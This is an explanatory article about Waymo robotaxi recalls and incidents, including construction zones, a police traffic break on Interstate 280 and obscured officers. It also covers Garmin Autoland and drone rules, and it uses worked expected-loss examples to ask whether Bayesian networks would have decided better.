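The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. A software update doesn't always end a problem. In November NHTSA opened a query into the school-bus recall because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo installed the update.

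According to the July filing, Waymo's cars entered construction zones because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. In an influence diagram, the first would be an error in the utilities and the second an error in the beliefs, and an engineer could look up which had occurred. If the car had assigned a probability of 0.9 to a construction zone and driven in anyway, the utilities would be wrong. If it had assigned 0.02, the fault would lie in the probability tables or the sensors. Waymo's update changed both recognition and priorities.

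### Fewer crashes and more closed lanes

Rivers also repeats Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This doesn't contradict the freeway record. Suppose that a fleet has 5 percent of the human crash rate almost everywhere, but is ten times as dangerous as a human driver in situations that make up one mile in 1,000. Its overall rate, relative to human drivers, is

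0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.06

or 94 percent fewer crashes. An average can't show whether a car makes good decisions in rare situations. None of the closed-lane incidents would appear in a crash rate anyway, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Construction workers were lucky or the cars were good at avoiding them, and 11 incidents are too few to tell which.

Deaths are even harder to compare. The California State Assembly counts 61.5 million miles driven by Waymo since 2023. US drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a nearly even chance of driving that far without a death.

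The incidents also come in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next will probably notice the cones, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software and may all make the same mistake. Seven cars entering one closure are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about the software than to seven, although each car endangered the workers.

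ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The order also bars driverless testing on freeways, so the evidence will presumably have to come from simulation, closed tracks and cars with a person at the wheel. Closed-lane incidents on freeways have probably fallen to zero, but only because the driverless cars no longer drive there.

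### The road block on Interstate 280

The police road block is a good test for a Bayesian network, because nothing on the road was hidden or broken. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes it. On 6 November the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on the northbound side of Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris, a routine procedure called a traffic break. A Waymo car reached the stopped line near John Daly Boulevard and looked for a way around it. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line. Rivers adds that it drove briefly on the shoulder. (Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates the event four days later, but the DMV and Potter agree on the 6th.)

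A network would have needed a node for what the police car is doing, with "holding traffic back" as one of its states. Its children would be things that cameras can detect, such as flashing lights, patrol cars spread across the lanes or weaving between them, and an empty road beyond. The empty road matters most. It normally means that passing is safe, but here the police had cleared it. Without the "holding traffic back" state, the network would therefore count the empty road as a reason to go, when it was the best evidence of a road block.

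Suppose that waiting has a loss of 1, passing has a loss of 0.5 from ordinary collision risk, and driving past officers who are holding traffic back adds a loss of 200. If the network has no state for officers holding traffic back, the expected loss of passing is 0.5 and the car goes. If it includes that state and gives it a probability of 0.05 whenever a patrol car with flashing lights is ahead, the expected loss of passing is 0.5 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.5 and the car waits. The car would wait at any probability above 0.0025, so an expert's estimate of 0.05 could be off by a factor of almost 20 without changing the decision, but leaving the state out would change it.

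Whether a designer would have thought of a rolling road block depends on where the designer learned to drive. According to *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California and was confused by the first, but slowed down and stayed behind it. A highway patrol officer would have listed it right away. Waymo's engineers had also come close to covering the situation. According to the July filing, the update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That improvement may never have applied on Interstate 280, which had debris but no construction zone. The filing doesn't describe how the cars respond to emergency vehicles elsewhere.

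A network without the state could still have done better if it had a general one, "there is a reason not to pass that isn't listed". The prior has to be low. At 0.02, passing any slow lorry would cost 4.5, and the car would never overtake anything. At 0.001 it costs 0.7, so the car overtakes lorries normally. The extra evidence at the road block is that human drivers weren't using the gap. Suppose that six drivers could have, that each would do so with probability 0.3 if nothing were wrong, and with probability 0.03 if something were. Six drivers waiting is then about seven times as probable if there is a reason to wait:

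| Network | Probability that passing is wrong | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state for a road block | 0 | **0.5** | 1 |
| "Holding traffic back" included | 0.05 | 10.5 | **1** |
| General state, no other drivers | 0.001 | **0.7** | 1 |
| General state, six drivers wait independently | 0.007 | 1.9 | **1** |
| General state, five drivers copy the first | 0.0014 | **0.8** | 1 |

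The last two rows differ only in whether the drivers decided independently. Drivers in a queue mostly copy the one in front, so counting all six as independent would give the right decision here from a false assumption, and the same assumption could make the car wait behind a row of badly parked vans. A network without the right state would probably have tried to pass too.

California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let emergency officials send an electronic request that a company's cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes. In a Bayesian network, such a message would be very strong evidence of a closure. But a patrol car leading traffic at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes, so the rule suits a fire or a police standoff better than a traffic break.

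### An officer hidden from view

The way a Bayesian network handles time might help with the problem behind the hand-signal recall. Reuters reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

A dynamic Bayesian network carries a belief forward when observations stop. Suppose the car is 99 percent sure that an officer is holding its lane, and that officers release a lane after 30 seconds on average, which is a chance of one in 30 each second. A bus then hides the officer for five seconds. The probability that the lane is still held is

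0.99 × (29/30)^5 = 0.84

Software that recorded "no officer" instead of "officer not visible" would go back to obeying the traffic light, which may be green. This is the same error as recording a lost camera frame as "no pedestrian".

If entering a held junction has a loss of 500 and waiting has a loss of 1, the car should wait until the probability that the junction is still held falls below 0.002, which takes about three minutes without a new sighting. Few drivers behind it would tolerate that wait, so asking a remote operator would be better. The recall concerns what the cars did, and Reuters doesn't say whether the software had lost track of the officer or failed in some other way. In the school-bus recall, the cars also stopped correctly and then started too early, but the cause may be different.

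### Aircraft that choose an airport

Garmin's Autoland, which is in service on light aircraft, makes a high-level decision close to one from the simulations. If the pilot can no longer fly, a passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It picks an airport and runway based on weather, fuel, terrain, and the runway's length and surface, then announces its plan by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engine.

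Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying in Colorado with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to the operator, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but decided to leave Autoland in control and let it make the other high-level decisions.

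Garmin's Autoland solves an easier problem than the forced-landing network of Coombes and colleagues, because it needs a working engine and chooses among runways in a database instead of unfamiliar fields. Garmin hasn't published the calculation that ranks the airports, so outsiders can't compare its penalties for distance or wind with the network's.

The Colorado landing mainly shows that the whole Autoland chain can work outside a test programme. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95 percent, so the case for Autoland rests on Garmin's certification tests.

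### Who answers for a drone out of sight

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules makes one certified person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for each flight of a small commercial drone. That person must normally keep the drone in sight and needs a waiver to fly it farther away. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate Part 108 for flights out of sight, which would make the company responsible instead of an individual pilot. The company would have to appoint an operations supervisor, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and step in when necessary.

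Under Part 107, a network that recommends an action does so to a pilot, who can be blamed for following bad advice or ignoring good advice. Under the proposal, a coordinator might watch many drones whose software makes most of the decisions, and the company would be responsible for the software's decisions as well as the coordinator's. This gives the company a reason to want decisions it can trace afterwards.

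### What companies say about their methods

Public descriptions of robotaxi software are short and describe systems that learn to drive from data. In December 2025 Waymo described a large neural model with one part that fuses sensor data quickly and another, a vision-language model, that interprets unusual scenes. A third part uses their output to predict what others will do and generate possible paths, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Tesla said a single neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets in version 12 of its driver-assistance software.

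Neither company mentions a Bayesian network that chooses manoeuvres, and no other operator seems to have disclosed one. In aircraft, the nearest equivalent is ACAS X, whose lookup tables come from a probabilistic model. A company could use a small network without mentioning it, for instance to diagnose faults. But a company whose decision method engineers can inspect would have good reason to tell regulators and the public about it.

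Learned driving systems can also output reasons for their actions, but a stated reason may have had no influence on the decision. DriveMind's readable probabilities for each manoeuvre, for example, don't affect its path. An engineer can test an explanation by changing the thing it names. If a car's stated reason for waiting is "patrol cars ahead", it should stop waiting when the engineer edits them out of the recorded scene and keep waiting when the engineer edits out something else. A Bayesian network passes this test by construction if its own output controls the car.

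Waymo's record can't show whether Bayesian networks would drive better or worse, because no fleet uses one for such decisions. The failures show which situations are hard, and the road-block example suggests that a network would have failed in some of the same ones. Engineers could make a fairer comparison with data Waymo already has. They could run a network on recordings of the 24 or more times its cars entered construction zones or closed lanes in 2026, stop each recording just before the car went in, and count how often the network would have advised against entering. They would also have to run it on thousands of ordinary freeway trips to count false alarms. The network's designers would need to be people who hadn't read the recall reports, because those who had would already know to include traffic cones in the network.
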